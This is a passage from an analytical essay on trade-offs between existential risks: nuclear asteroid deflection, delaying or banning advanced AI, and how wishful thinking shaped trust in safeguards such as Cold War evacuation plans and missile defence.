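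They also apply the model to seven real dangers, using estimates they call speculative and largely illustrative. Averting any one of the seven is worth its cost, and averting all seven is better than averting none. With moderate aversion to risk, however, the best plan leaves out earthquakes and a climate catastrophe. With stronger aversion, the plan includes the climate catastrophe, which is unlikely but very severe, and leaves out bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes. In a version of the model where society can buy partial protection at a steady rate, it should generally avert some catastrophes completely, ignore others, and partly reduce at most one, rather than spread its effort thinly across all of them.

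Martin and Pindyck model catastrophes that happen repeatedly and leave survivors. In their model, other dangers make averting a catastrophe more valuable, whereas the survival formula showed that other dangers make averting an extinction risk less valuable. We therefore can't use their seven-item plan to rank existential risks, but the budget problem remains, because money that society spends on averting one catastrophe changes what it can afford to do about the rest.

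### Whether all existential catastrophes are equally bad

Bostrom wrote that the idea of existential risk is most useful if likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls this assumption "Dichotomy". If the assumption is true, all existential catastrophes are about equally bad, and little else has much effect on the long-term future.

The paper considers several reasons for believing it. One is that any sufficiently good civilisation might gradually approach the best possible one, as a planet's gravity pulls in any object that comes close enough. The paper's counterexample is an immortal dictator who holds power permanently. The resulting society could be terrible, excellent or anything in between, depending on what the dictator wants, and the dictator might learn what is good and not care. Another reason is that value may have a ceiling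 that most flourishing futures come close to. The paper argues that neither reason is strong enough, and that groups with different aims may divide the future's resources among themselves, which would lead to futures of middling value.

It then separates two ways in which an action can do good:

overall gain = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

P is the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe, and K is the average value of the future if humanity avoids one. The subscript 0 means without the action and 1 means with it. In the paper's main example, terrorists with advanced bioweapons pose a 1% risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove that risk, but would make civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times by reducing diversity and locking in authoritarian control. If K₀ is 1, the change in expected value is 0.01 × 1 + 1 × (−0.05) = −0.04. Under maxipok,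 we should create the government even though it would reduce the expected value of the future from 0.99 to 0.95. *Against Maxipok* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) makes the same case more briefly.

The weak point is the claim that the 5% loss would last. Governments fall and cultures change, so the loss could be reversed, unlike extinction. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that this century might nonetheless bring a permanent "lock-in" of institutions and values, especially once advanced AI exists. A reader who doubts this prediction has good reason to stay closer to maxipok.

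Some catastrophes that clearly count as existential may be worse than extinction. Suppose a measure lowers the chance of extinction from 5% to 2% but raises the chance of a permanent future full of suffering from 1% to 2%. Total existential risk falls from 6% to 4%, so the chance of a good future rises by two percentage points. If a good future is worth 1, extinction 0, and the future of suffering −s, the measure helps only if s is less than 2. Knutsson would reject it whatever the value of s, because it makes large-scale suffering more likely.

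Even two causes of extinction might differ in the value of the future they destroy. Trammell points out that an asteroid is equally likely to hit a peaceful or a violent civilisation, while nuclear war is more likely to end a violent one. Suppose humanity is equally likely to be peaceful by nature, with a future worth 1, or violent, with a future worth 0.2. Deflecting an asteroid saves a future worth 0.6 on average. If the chance of nuclear war is 1% for a peaceful humanity and 9% for a violent one, then 90% of the wars we might prevent would have ended a violent humanity, and preventing one saves a future worth 0.28 on average. Preventing extinction by asteroid would therefore be worth about twice as much as preventing equally likely extinction by war.

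Readers of Trammell's post raised good objections. One pointed out that an accidental war is little evidence about human nature, and Trammell conceded that this might leave little difference between the two causes. Another argued that behaviour depends heavily on circumstances, so even a deliberate war would be weak evidence of how people will behave in the distant future. A third had often used this kind of reasoning to set priorities but wasn't sure it had ever led to a useful conclusion. Trammell's argument refutes the idea that all extinctions must destroy the same value, but there is little evidence for any particular adjustment.

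### Nuclear explosives against asteroids

A nuclear device that explodes some distance from an asteroid vaporises part of its surface, which pushes the asteroid off course. With a decade's warning, changing the asteroid's speed by a few centimetres per second may be enough to make it miss Earth.

In *Nuclear Nonsolution*, Marcialis, Barlow and Lebofsky (2018) reject the use of nuclear explosives against asteroids. They write that researchers who work on dangerous asteroids discarded the idea long ago because of analysis and physics, not political correctness. Their opening example is an asteroid 10 to 50 metres across. GCRI's Baum argues that if governments also use other methods of deflection, they may need nuclear explosives only for the largest and most imminent asteroids. The two positions are more compatible than they look, since nuclear explosives could be pointless against small asteroids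 and still be the only defence against a large one that astronomers discover late.

Under the no-increase rule, a government may not start a programme to deflect asteroids with nuclear weapons if it would make nuclear war even slightly more likely. But the rule can also forbid disarmament. An article in Scientific American presents a NASA report on asteroid deflection as a counterargument to abolishing nuclear weapons. If scrapping the last warheads would raise the asteroid risk at all, the rule forbids it, however much it would reduce the risk of war.

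Comparing the two risks is more useful, because it limits how much a programme may add to the risk of war. The earlier limit of 1 in 100 million a year assumed that nuclear explosives would remove the whole asteroid risk. If other methods could deal with nine-tenths of it, a programme would have to add less than 1 in a billion a year to the risk of extinction by war to reduce the overall risk of extinction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, the superforecasters' medians imply that about 1 in 54 nuclear wars that kill a tenth of humanity would go on to cause extinction. At that rate, the programme lowers the risk of extinction only if it raises the annual chance of such a war by less than about 1 in 19 million, a difference too small for anyone to measure.

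Baum doesn't reach a firm conclusion, partly because nuclear weapons might make wars more destructive or might deter them. He thinks, with low confidence, that nuclear deflection would tend to raise overall risk. In a later paper, *Accounting for Violent Conflict Risk in Planetary Defense Decisions*, he argues that people who plan asteroid defences should routinely consider the risk of conflict.

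Refusing to use nuclear explosives against an asteroid can also go badly. *2019 PDC Mitigation Mission Options* (Barbee, Chodas and colleagues, 2019) describes a fictional emergency for a planetary defence exercise. Governments send six spacecraft to ram an approaching asteroid. One fails at launch, two break down on the way, and the others accidentally break the asteroid apart when they hit it. Governments don't use nuclear devices because they can't resolve the controversy over them in time. Because the scenario is fictional, it isn't evidence of how likely such a failure is, but it does suggest that governments should decide beforehand what would justify launching a nuclear device. Finding asteroids earlier would reduce the need for nuclear explosives without making war more likely.

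### Slowing or stopping advanced AI

The dispute about AI also involves trading one risk against another, but the numbers are much larger and less certain. In a 2023 *Time* essay, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large AI training runs and wrote that nuclear-armed allies should be willing to run some risk of a nuclear exchange to enforce it. The investor Marc Andreessen took the opposite side in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), arguing that any slowdown in AI will cost lives and that letting people die when AI could have saved them is a form of murder.

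Numbers make Andreessen's point easier to assess. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, so a year's delay would mean 6 million more deaths. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people. If we count only people alive today, and count each life equally, the delay is worthwhile when it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. If AI would prevent every death, that threshold rises to 0.75 points. Someone who also counts future generations would accept the delay for a much smaller reduction in risk. Bostrom estimated in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that, for a utilitarian, lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

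Delaying advanced AI can also add to existential risk. GCRI notes that advanced AI could reduce other dangers as well as create new ones. If those other dangers add up to 0.1 percentage points of existential risk a year and AI would end them, a ten-year delay adds about one percentage point. To lower total risk, the delay would have to reduce the risk from AI by more than that.

The debate in 2026 is also about what people could do with the extra time. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests delaying artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can), perhaps through international agreements or limits on computing power, so that humanity has longer to deliberate before any lock-in. A delay could improve the future even if it didn't change the chance of extinction. But if enforcing the delay required a powerful and permanent world authority, it could cause the same kind of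 loss as the world government in the paper's example.

A permanent stop differs from a delay because, on Bostrom's definition, never reaching an advanced level of technology is an existential catastrophe. Anyone who combines that definition with the no-increase rule may neither build dangerous AI nor ban it forever. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) think this conflict comes from the definition. It puts a billion years of sustainable, equal life without major technological progress in the same class as extinction by nuclear war, and they doubt that many people would agree. They also criticise researchers for recommending work on safer AI while neglecting bans and moratoriums. As a precedent, they cite a 1976 treaty that seems to have curtailed research on changing the weather for military purposes. AI has far more commercial uses, so a ban on it would probably be harder to maintain.

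### How far such calculations can be trusted

The verdict on Yudkowsky's proposal depends heavily on what the calculation includes. Suppose enforcing a ban would halve the risk of extinction from AI. The superforecasters in the tournament put that risk at 0.38%, so the ban would remove 0.19 percentage points. If only extinction counts, and 1 in 54 very large nuclear wars would cause it, planners could accept a rise of up to ten percentage points in the chance of such a war. Each of those wars would kill at least 800 million people. If planners count everyone alive today equally, whether or not humanity survives, the limit falls to 1.6 points. Dividing one median by another is crude, and halving the risk is an invented figure. Someone who thinks AI is much more likely to cause extinction, as Yudkowsky does, would get higher limits from both calculations.

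Cremer and Kemp worry that people will use sums like these to justify dangerous acts. They point out that Bostrom's papers discuss worldwide surveillance and, in some circumstances, pre-emptively violating another country's sovereignty to stop a technology that could cause extinction. Governments have often used smaller threats to take emergency powers and keep them. The United States justified letting one person order a nuclear attack by citing the danger of sudden nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments had more emergency powers, even after the researchers accounted for the severity of the disaster.

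That study is weaker evidence than it may seem, because governments that handle disasters badly may also be the ones that give themselves the most power. The historical cases are more persuasive, but they mostly involve leaders who exaggerated a threat or ignored the harm their response would do, which a full comparison would include. The total-risk rule makes abuse easier because it leaves out every harm that isn't existential. If the future is assumed to be vast, the rule could justify killing tens of millions of people for a claimed reduction in risk of a millionth of a percentage point, and nobody could check that claim.

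Cremer and Kemp want assemblies of ordinary citizens to review such proposals, since those citizens would bear the risk. They also want researchers to be cautious about the measures they recommend. Comparing risks can also support firm limits. Suppose a justified pre-emptive strike on an AI project would lower total existential risk by two percentage points, while a mistaken strike would raise it by one. If leaders who feel sure that a strike is justified are right only a quarter of the time, their strikes raise the risk by a quarter of a point on average. A complete ban on such strikes would then make humanity safer, even though it would prevent the few that would have helped.

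## How wanting a way out changes what people believe about it

Someone who has to choose between two grave risks has reason to hope that the choice is unnecessary. Suppose, with invented figures, that a programme to deflect asteroids with nuclear explosives would reduce existential risk by 8 in a million. It would also add 20 in a million through nuclear war, unless a proposed system of international controls stops anyone from using the explosives as weapons. An official who finds the choice painful will want the controls to work, because that would remove the dilemma, and this wish may raise the official's estimate of how likely they are to work.

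Wishful thinking of this kind is a form of motivated reasoning, in which people's wishes influence their conclusions. The psychologist Ziva Kunda, who reviewed the evidence for motivated reasoning in 1990, thought that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can reasonably justify it from the information they have (as described in Krizan and Windschitl, 2007, *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*).

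People can justify a belief by testing unwelcome evidence more strictly than welcome evidence. In a 1987 experiment, Kunda gave people an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little, while men's opinions did not depend on their consumption. Ditto and Lopez (1992) had students test themselves for a fictitious enzyme deficiency with a strip of paper. Students who thought the result was bad news took longer to accept it and repeated the test more often. Rechecking bad news can be sensible, but someone who checks good news less carefully will believe too much of it.

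Suppose the official starts out thinking that the controls have a 50% chance of working, and then reads ten reports. Five favourable reports each double the odds and five unfavourable ones each halve them, so an impartial reader ends up back at 50%. If the official accepts all the favourable reports but finds reasons to dismiss two of the unfavourable ones, the odds rise to 4 to 1, or 80%. At 50%, the asteroid programme would add an average of 10 in a million to the risk of war while removing 8 in a million of asteroid risk, so it would do more harm than good. At 80%, it would seem to add only 4 in a million. The official may have had fair objections to the two dismissed reports, since most studies have flaws, but should have looked just as hard for flaws in the favourable ones.

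### What a comforting belief costs

Economists describe wishful thinking as giving up accuracy for comfort. In a 1982 paper, Akerlof and Dickens imagined workers in a dangerous industry who would rather believe their job is safe. The workers gain peace of mind, but are worse off later if they turn down safety equipment that is worth buying. Brunnermeier and Parker (2005) applied the idea more generally, to people whose beliefs strike the best balance between the pleasure of hopeful expectations and the harm from worse decisions. The theory can predict people's behaviour even if they don't make this calculation consciously.

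Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) use a simple version in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*. Suppose someone facing a threat shifts a belief by an amount d away from what the evidence supports and towards what they would like to be true. The comfort they gain is b × d, where b is larger for more anxious people and worse threats. The cost is

½ × M × d² + λ × d².

M is the prize for being accurate, and λ (lambda) is the difficulty of deceiving oneself, which increases as the evidence gets clearer. The person does best when

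d = b / (M + 2λ).

In this model, a little self-deception always does more good than harm, because comfort grows in proportion to d while harm grows with its square. A shift of 1 percentage point brings a tenth of the comfort of a 10-point shift, but only a hundredth of the harm.

If b is 0.2, M is 1 and λ is 0.5, the best shift is 10 points. If the prize for accuracy, M, falls to zero, the best shift rises to 20 points. If the evidence also becomes vaguer, so that λ falls to 0.25, the best shift rises to 40 points.

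People gain little personally from being right about existential risks, and the evidence is vague. One citizen's opinion about asteroid defence almost never changes what a government does, so being wrong does that citizen practically no harm. But if millions of citizens believe in the same safeguard because it comforts them, the government may rely on it, and everyone suffers if it fails. Each of them would still have gained comfort from the belief, and no single change of mind would have altered the policy.

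A citizen who cared equally about everyone would have a much better reason to be accurate. A 1 in 10 million chance of deciding whether eight billion people live or die is worth 800 lives on average. But the bird survey and similar studies suggest that people's concern does not grow in proportion to the number of lives at stake. Officials who run a programme influence the outcome far more, so the model predicts that they will deceive themselves less, unless the job also makes them more anxious.

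### How a threat affects what people see

Engelmann and colleagues tested the model in experiments where people had to identify a pattern. In the first, a striped patch flashed on a screen for 0.15 seconds, and 60 participants in Amsterdam said whether it tilted left or right. If it tilted in one particular direction, the participant had a one in three chance of receiving a mild but painful electric shock within eight seconds. Participants' answers didn't affect the shock, and they could win money by being accurate, so they had no practical reason to favour the harmless direction.

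Participants still recognised the harmless pattern more often than the one linked to a shock. Engelmann and colleagues found the same bias in three online experiments that replaced the shock with a possible loss of money.

| Participants | What they had to judge | Threat | Accuracy gap between harmless and threatening patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Tilt of one striped patch | Electric shock | 4.1 points |
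| 221 | Tilt of one striped patch | Losing £0.10 or £5 | 16.5 points |
| 426 | Overall tilt of eight patches | Losing £1 | 4.3 points |
| 407 | Main colour of 100 dots | Losing £1 | 8.5 points |

The gap in accuracy between harmless and threatening patterns overstates how much people's beliefs changed. Someone who leans towards the harmless answer does better on harmless patterns and worse on threatening ones, so the same bias adds to the gap twice. In the shock experiment, half the patterns were threatening, and participants on average gave a 48.6% probability that they had just seen one.

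Clearer evidence reduced the bias in all four experiments. In the shock experiment, the gap was about 8 points for the patches hardest to judge and about 2.5 points for the others, and the smaller gap was not statistically significant. These results match the model's prediction that people deceive themselves more easily when the evidence is vague.

Larger prizes for accuracy were less effective than the model predicts. The high prize was 20 times the low one in the shock experiment and up to 200 times in the others. In the first three experiments, people took longer to answer when more money was at stake, and those in the online experiments also said they concentrated harder, but they were no more accurate and no less biased. In the fourth, people had up to 40 seconds to look at the dots and could count them. Larger prizes reduced the bias among people who sometimes counted, and those who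 always counted showed no significant bias. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the main result because people chose for themselves whether to count. Still, they suggest that higher stakes help only when people can use the extra effort to get better evidence.

Engelmann and colleagues propose a different model to fit these results. In it, people can deceive themselves freely up to a limit set by the clarity of the evidence, and not at all beyond it. If that is right, vague evidence matters more to what people believe about existential risk than the original model implies, and how little they personally lose by being wrong matters less. Telling people how much depends on their judgement would then do little good without better evidence.

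The size of the threat also had little effect on the accuracy gap. Raising the possible loss from £0.10 to £5 made participants more anxious (4.15 instead of 3.39 on a five-point scale), but the gap grew by only 2.7 points, which could easily be chance. We therefore can't assume that people will deceive themselves more about extinction just because it is so much worse than losing money.

A fifth experiment, with 600 people, helps explain why earlier studies, which had mostly offered people something to win, often found no wishful thinking. Half the participants started with £16 and lost 50p whenever one of the patterns appeared. The others started with nothing and gained 50p whenever the other pattern appeared, so both groups could expect to finish with £8. The group facing losses had an accuracy gap of about 14 points in favour of the harmless pattern. The group hoping for gains had a gap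 of about 5 points in the opposite direction, as if they were pessimistic about winning. Like the first group, a person who wants to escape a choice between two catastrophes is afraid of losing something.

### When praise makes a technology look safer

A safeguard can have dangers of its own, as the nuclear deflection programme does, and people may underestimate those dangers if they like what it is meant to do. The standard evidence for this is the experiment Yudkowsky described, reported in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000). In it, 219 students rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, before and after reading a short text about either the risks or the benefits of each.

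After reading that nuclear power had a good safety record, students lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61. They also raised their rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text had not mentioned any. Individual responses were less consistent, and the study's texts moved the targeted rating in the intended direction only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved as predicted in 45% of cases, stayed the same in 31% and moved the opposite way in 23%.

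Efendić, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with 1,552 British and American participants in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*.

| What people read about | Rating of the other quality | Average change (ten-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| High benefits | Risk | −0.62 |
| Low benefits | Risk | −0.14 |
| High risks | Benefit | −1.01 |
| Low risks | Benefit | +0.74 |

Three of the four changes went in the predicted direction, but people who read about low benefits did not rate the technology as riskier. The first row matters most for safeguards, because praising a technology's benefits made it look safer.

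Neither experiment measured whether feelings caused the changes, and Efendić and colleagues say a less emotional explanation remains possible. For example, people may assume that society would not rely so heavily on a technology unless it was reasonably safe, or they may simply understand "beneficial" as "good" and "risky" as "bad". The participants also had no personal dilemma to escape, so these results show that a favourable impression can spread from one judgement to another, not that people were deceiving themselves. Someone who already wants a safeguard to work will probably have a favourable impression of it before reading anything.

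### When moral judgements change beliefs about facts

People who refuse a trade on moral grounds can avoid discomfort by believing that it would not work anyway. Liu and Ditto (2013) tested this in *What Dilemma?* using real controversies and variations on the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which killing one person would save several others. The more immoral people thought an act was in itself, the less good and the more harm they expected it to do.

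That correlation could arise because people condemn acts that they expect to do harm, so in another experiment Liu and Ditto gave people essays arguing that capital punishment was inherently right or inherently wrong. The essays contained no information about its practical drawbacks and benefits, but readers' beliefs about these shifted to match the essay's moral position. This is good evidence that moral judgements can change factual beliefs, at least for a short time. Some readers may have reasoned that a practice with such strong moral arguments against it probably had practical problems too, which would be a weak inference but not wishful thinking.

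People's factual beliefs matched their moral views more closely when they had strong moral convictions and thought they were well informed. Pacific Standard's *Red 'Facts,' Blue 'Facts'* reports that Liu and Ditto found this particularly disheartening, because it describes many people in politics and the media. It could also describe people who work on existential risks. We can't tell from a correlation whether knowledge helps people defend what they already believe or strong feelings lead them to overrate their knowledge.

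Some people also see nothing wrong with letting morality influence their beliefs. *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief* reports three studies in which participants treated moral considerations as legitimate grounds for believing things the evidence did not support, such as that a friend accused of a crime was innocent. People might similarly feel that doubting a safeguard is disloyal to those who built it, or that giving up hope is wrong when so many lives are at stake.

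### When every consideration favours one side

A person can completely avoid facing a trade-off by believing that every consideration supports the same choice. The political scientist Robert Jervis described an example in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). In the debate over banning nuclear tests, supporters of a ban tended to believe that testing seriously endangered health, would not improve weapons much, and increased international tension. Opponents tended to believe the reverse on all three points. But the harm fallout does to health has no bearing on how much weapons designers can learn from a test. Baron calls this pattern "belief overkill" in his textbook *Thinking and Deciding*.

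People's beliefs inevitably agree to some extent with the policies they support, because they choose policies that fit their beliefs. Suppose three unrelated considerations are each equally likely to favour or oppose a ban, and people support the ban if they think at least two favour it. A quarter of its supporters will think all three favour it, and the other three-quarters will recognise one point against it. If almost none of the supporters recognise a point against it, something other than this choice must be aligning their beliefs.

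Someone who distrusts weapons laboratories could reasonably doubt their claims about both safety and military benefits without wishing either to be false. *Not by desire alone* suggests that people may also adjust their predictions to fit their preferences because they like their beliefs to be consistent. This differs from wanting comfort, since the desire for consistency could make someone who disliked a safeguard from the start more pessimistic about it.

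Groups can strengthen the pattern. In *What Is Right Is Right*, a chapter about American politics, Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto describe how people start to see an issue in moral terms, find factual justifications for their position, and then get support for these beliefs from others. In a related chapter, *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*, Liu, Wojcik and Ditto argue that people confuse what is morally good with what works. Groups with different values then disagree about facts as well, which makes their political conflicts worse.

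In the asteroid case, a supporter of nuclear deflection might believe that asteroids are a serious danger, that explosives would stop them, that nothing else would, and that no government would misuse the programme. An opponent might believe the opposite on all four. Neither then has to accept one danger to reduce another, and neither has much reason to look for a design that would reduce both. They would probably make more progress by discussing each claim separately, starting with any they could test.

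### How far wishes change probability estimates

Researchers disagree about how strong and how common wishful thinking is. People often expect what they want, but that does not show that wanting it made them expect it. Before the 1932 American presidential election, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters predicted that he would win, while 73% of Hoover's supporters predicted that Hoover would. Krizan and Windschitl point out that knowledge about a candidate may influence both a person's vote and their prediction, and that some voters prefer whoever they expect to win. They therefore reviewed only experiments that varied how desirable an outcome was and gave participants no control over it, and they called the resulting evidence "surprisingly thin".

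The results depended on what researchers asked. As Engelmann and colleagues summarise the review, people tended to predict the outcomes they wanted, but their confidence and probability estimates showed no clear bias. *Wishful Thinking about the Future*, a later article by Krizan and Windschitl, also emphasises this difference. *The Desirability Bias In Predictions* offers biased guessing as an explanation. People may judge the chances realistically, but when they must choose between answers and have no good reason to prefer either, they choose the outcome they want.

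Biased guessing could explain much of what Engelmann and colleagues found in their online experiments, which only asked participants to choose between two answers. When participants judging a single patch faced no possible loss, they were right about 71% of the time. If they either saw the patch clearly or had no idea, they were guessing on about 58% of trials. Picking the harmless answer in 64% of those guesses, instead of half, would then produce the whole 16.5-point gap. The shock experiment had only 60 participants, but it is better evidence that people's beliefs changed, because participants also earned money for reporting their confidence accurately, and their confidence showed a similar bias.

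A biased guess can matter as much as a biased belief when the decision is yes or no. A government has to approve or reject a nuclear deflection programme. An adviser who thinks the controls are as likely to fail as to work, but has to say whether they will work, may say yes. Asking advisers for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers might reduce this bias.

Critics have also challenged some of the best-known evidence for optimism about personal risks. In one kind of study, people estimate their chance of some misfortune, learn how often it happens to people like them, and then estimate their chance again. Sharot and colleagues reported in 2011 that people changed their estimates more after good news than after bad. But *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating* (Shah, Harris and colleagues, 2016) used simulations to argue that the method was inappropriate, and found no evidence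 of the bias in five new experiments.

One problem is telling good news from bad. A non-smoker might think that the average person has a 10% chance of a lung disease but that her own chance is 2%. If she then learns that the average is 6%, that is good news, because the disease is less common than she thought. But researchers who compare the 6% with her own estimate of 2% will count it as bad news. If she sensibly leaves her estimate unchanged or lowers it, they will conclude that she ignored a warning.

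If the method itself creates apparent optimism, it should also make people look pessimistic about rare good events. Discover's *The Myth of the Optimism Bias?* reports that Shah and colleagues made this prediction and confirmed it. Defenders of optimism bias still dispute the critique. The critique matters less for Engelmann's experiments, which did not rely on people's estimates of their own risks and varied which patterns were threatening.

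People can also be slow to change their minds for reasons unrelated to their wishes. *A descriptive Bayesian account of optimism in belief revision* compared people with an ideal reasoner and found widespread "conservatism", meaning that they changed their beliefs less than the evidence justified. Someone who first heard good things about a safeguard might therefore remain too confident in it after several failed tests, even with no wish for it to work, so persistent confidence alone is not enough to diagnose wishful thinking.

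### Why existential risks may give wishes more room

In many of the experiments behind these doubts, people predicted outcomes they would soon learn, such as which card someone would draw from a deck. Krizan and Windschitl think wishful thinking is weaker when people expect to find out whether they were right, because they don't want to be badly wrong or disappointed. Krizan and Windschitl find the general evidence for motivated reasoning compelling, but note that much of it concerns judgements nobody expects to check, such as how convincing an argument is.

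A claim that a safeguard would prevent extinction is closer to those judgements than to a bet on a card. Events would test it only if the catastrophe began, and if the safeguard failed, nobody would be left to record the failure, just as nobody would be left to record that a forecast had wrongly ruled out extinction. Wishes may therefore influence beliefs about existential risks more than they influenced estimates in the card experiments. This is an inference. Parts of a safeguard can often still be tested, however. Engineers can check whether a detector works, for example, and its designers may be more careful about what they claim if they know someone will check.

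Expertise may not protect people much from wishful thinking. Massey (2011) raises the possibility that experience helps people tell likely outcomes from unlikely ones without making them less optimistic, because it also gives them more ways to justify what they want to believe. For example, an expert who knows a test's weaknesses can find more reasons to dismiss an unwelcome result.

Fear can also raise people's estimates of a danger. Efendić and colleagues cite an experiment in which people judged a risk higher after seeing photographs of houses in flooded areas. Some people also expect the worst to protect themselves from disappointment. In Engelmann's experiments, some participants leaned towards the threatening pattern. So we can't assume that someone frightened of nuclear war will think it unlikely.

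Fear of a danger and hope for a safeguard can together seriously distort a comparison between risks. Suppose a pandemic has a 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and a proposed defence has a 50% chance of stopping it. The defence would remove 0.5 percentage points of risk and leave 0.5. A frightened person might put the danger at 2% and the defence's chance of working at 80%, which would mean it removes 1.6 points and leaves 0.4. The two mistakes almost cancel out in the estimate of the remaining risk, so that estimate looks reasonable, but they make the defence seem more than three times as valuable as it is. The defence could then win funding over a better project against another risk.

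None of these experiments concerned extinction. Participants faced brief shocks, small losses or questions about familiar technologies and policies, and nobody had to choose between two catastrophes. The mechanism also works only if people find the choice painful. If Yudkowsky is right that most people discuss extinction calmly, they may have little distress to relieve. It is more likely to affect people who take the danger seriously and have to decide what to do about it, such as the officials who planned civil defence and missile defence during the Cold War.

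## Safeguards that were trusted beyond the evidence

A safeguard can fail even when everyone judged it correctly, since one with a 90% chance of working fails one time in ten. Engineers also make honest mistakes. A failure alone therefore doesn't show that people trusted the safeguard because they wanted to. To separate wishful belief from honest error, we can ask three questions about the people who needed the safeguard to work. Were they more confident than equally informed people who didn't need it? Did they examine bad news more strictly than good news? Did they ever say what result would prove them wrong?

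None of the answers is conclusive. People who run a programme may be confident because they know more about it, or because only believers applied for the job. Unwelcome evidence is sometimes weak, and some claims are inherently hard to test. Officials may also be bluffing, since a defence deters an attacker only if the attacker thinks it might work. Researchers could vary what people stood to lose in the experiments on wishful thinking, but with historical cases we can only look for several signs that support the same conclusion.

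### Evacuating cities before a nuclear war

In the late 1970s and early 1980s, the United States planned to evacuate its cities if nuclear war seemed close. City residents would drive to small towns, which would feed them and help them build fallout shelters. The Federal Emergency Management Agency claimed that, with about a week's warning, this "crisis relocation" could allow roughly 80% of the population to survive a large Soviet attack.

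In *Mission Improbable*, the sociologist Lee Clarke (1999) calls such plans "fantasy documents". An organisation writes one when people expect it to control something that nobody knows how to control. The plan does little to prepare anyone for the disaster, but it reassures people that experts can handle it. Clarke found the same pattern in plans for cleaning up huge oil spills and for evacuating Long Island after a nuclear power accident. Planners make the unknown event look manageable by treating it as a larger version of a familiar one. For example, they liken evacuating a country before a nuclear war to evacuating a coast before a hurricane, although a hurricane doesn't target people and leaves the rest of the country able to help.

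Defenders of civil defence were right about some of the physics. Radiation from fallout drops about tenfold for every sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion, so after two days it is about a hundredth of what it was after an hour. Roughly a metre of packed earth cuts it by a further factor of about a thousand. People far from the explosions could therefore survive in simple shelters. Thomas K. Jones, a Pentagon official, went much further when he told the journalist Robert Scheer that with enough shovels "everybody's going to make it". Survivors would also need food, clean water and hospitals afterwards, which earth shelters don't provide.

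A plan can also be much less reliable than its supporters claim and still be worth having. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of people would survive if an evacuation worked and 50% if it didn't, and that it had an even chance of working. The expected survival rate would be 65%, well below the 80% its supporters advertised, but the plan would still save 15% of the population. Critics replied that an evacuation might convince the Soviet Union that an American attack was coming. If so, it could have made the war more likely.

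The 80% figure was hard to test. It depended on a week's warning, orderly roads and an enemy who didn't change targets, and only a war could have shown whether all three would hold at once. Planners could have tested parts of it, such as whether a small town could feed several times its population for a month. Many of the local governments that would have had to carry out the plans refused to take part, and the agency gave up on crisis relocation in the mid-1980s. The officials responsible for the plan were more confident than the people who had to use it, as we would expect from wishful thinking. But we can't tell how many of those officials believed the figure and how many repeated it because it was their job.

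### Missile defence from 1983 to the Golden Dome

In March 1983, President Ronald Reagan asked scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". He presented this as an escape from a painful choice, because the United States could then protect its people without threatening to kill millions of Soviet citizens in return. He was calling for research, and he said the task might take until the end of the century or longer. In 1987, an American Physical Society study group examined the lasers and particle beams proposed for the resulting programme. It concluded that even deciding whether they could work would take a decade or more of intensive research.

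The American Physical Society's latest review, *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), assesses whether the United States could manage the much easier task of stopping one long-range missile from North Korea, or ten launched in quick succession. It concludes that existing defences are unreliable and will probably remain so for 15 years. *Physicists Argue US ICBM Defenses are Unreliable* (Thomas, 2022) reported that the first edition had reached much the same conclusion.

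The only system now defending the continental United States against such missiles has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. They are meant to collide with a warhead in space, where there is no air to slow a light balloon, so it travels as fast as a heavy warhead. An attacker can therefore release many decoys, or hide the warhead inside a balloon. The interceptors hit their targets in 11 of 20 tests between 1999 and the review, but the tests were easier than a real attack. When testers used decoys, they made them much brighter or dimmer than the target and gave the interceptor data on the difference in advance. In every successful test, they had also chosen a time when the sun would light the target against a dark background.

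Firing several interceptors at each warhead improves the defense but does not make it reliable. If each interceptor has a 55% chance of hitting and their failures are independent, four of them have a 96% chance of stopping one warhead (1 − 0.45⁴). Against ten missiles with one warhead each, the chance of stopping all ten is still only 66%, and the attempt would use 40 of the 44 interceptors. The failures are also probably not independent, because a decoy that diverts one interceptor will probably divert the next. If there is a 20% chance that all four would target the wrong object, the chance of stopping even one warhead falls from 96% to 77%.

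There is reasonable evidence that officials held good and bad news to different standards. In 1998, a panel led by General Larry Welch warned of a "rush to failure". To meet a presidential deadline of 2004, the Pentagon still exempted the system from its usual rule of testing weapons before buying them. It installed most of the interceptors before their design had passed an intercept test. In 2012, the National Academies recommended a complete overhaul, but the Pentagon chose gradual improvements. The American Physical Society also reports that the agency in charge uses optimistic computer models, and that its models of enemy missiles have not been independently validated.

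These decisions don't show what officials privately believed. The agency says that tests send a message to potential enemies, so a failure is embarrassing and a hard test is risky even for an official with no illusions about the system. Political pressure and a wish to deter North Korea could produce the same record as wishful thinking. Tests could also have contradicted the narrow claim that an interceptor can hit a target all along, and nine of them did.

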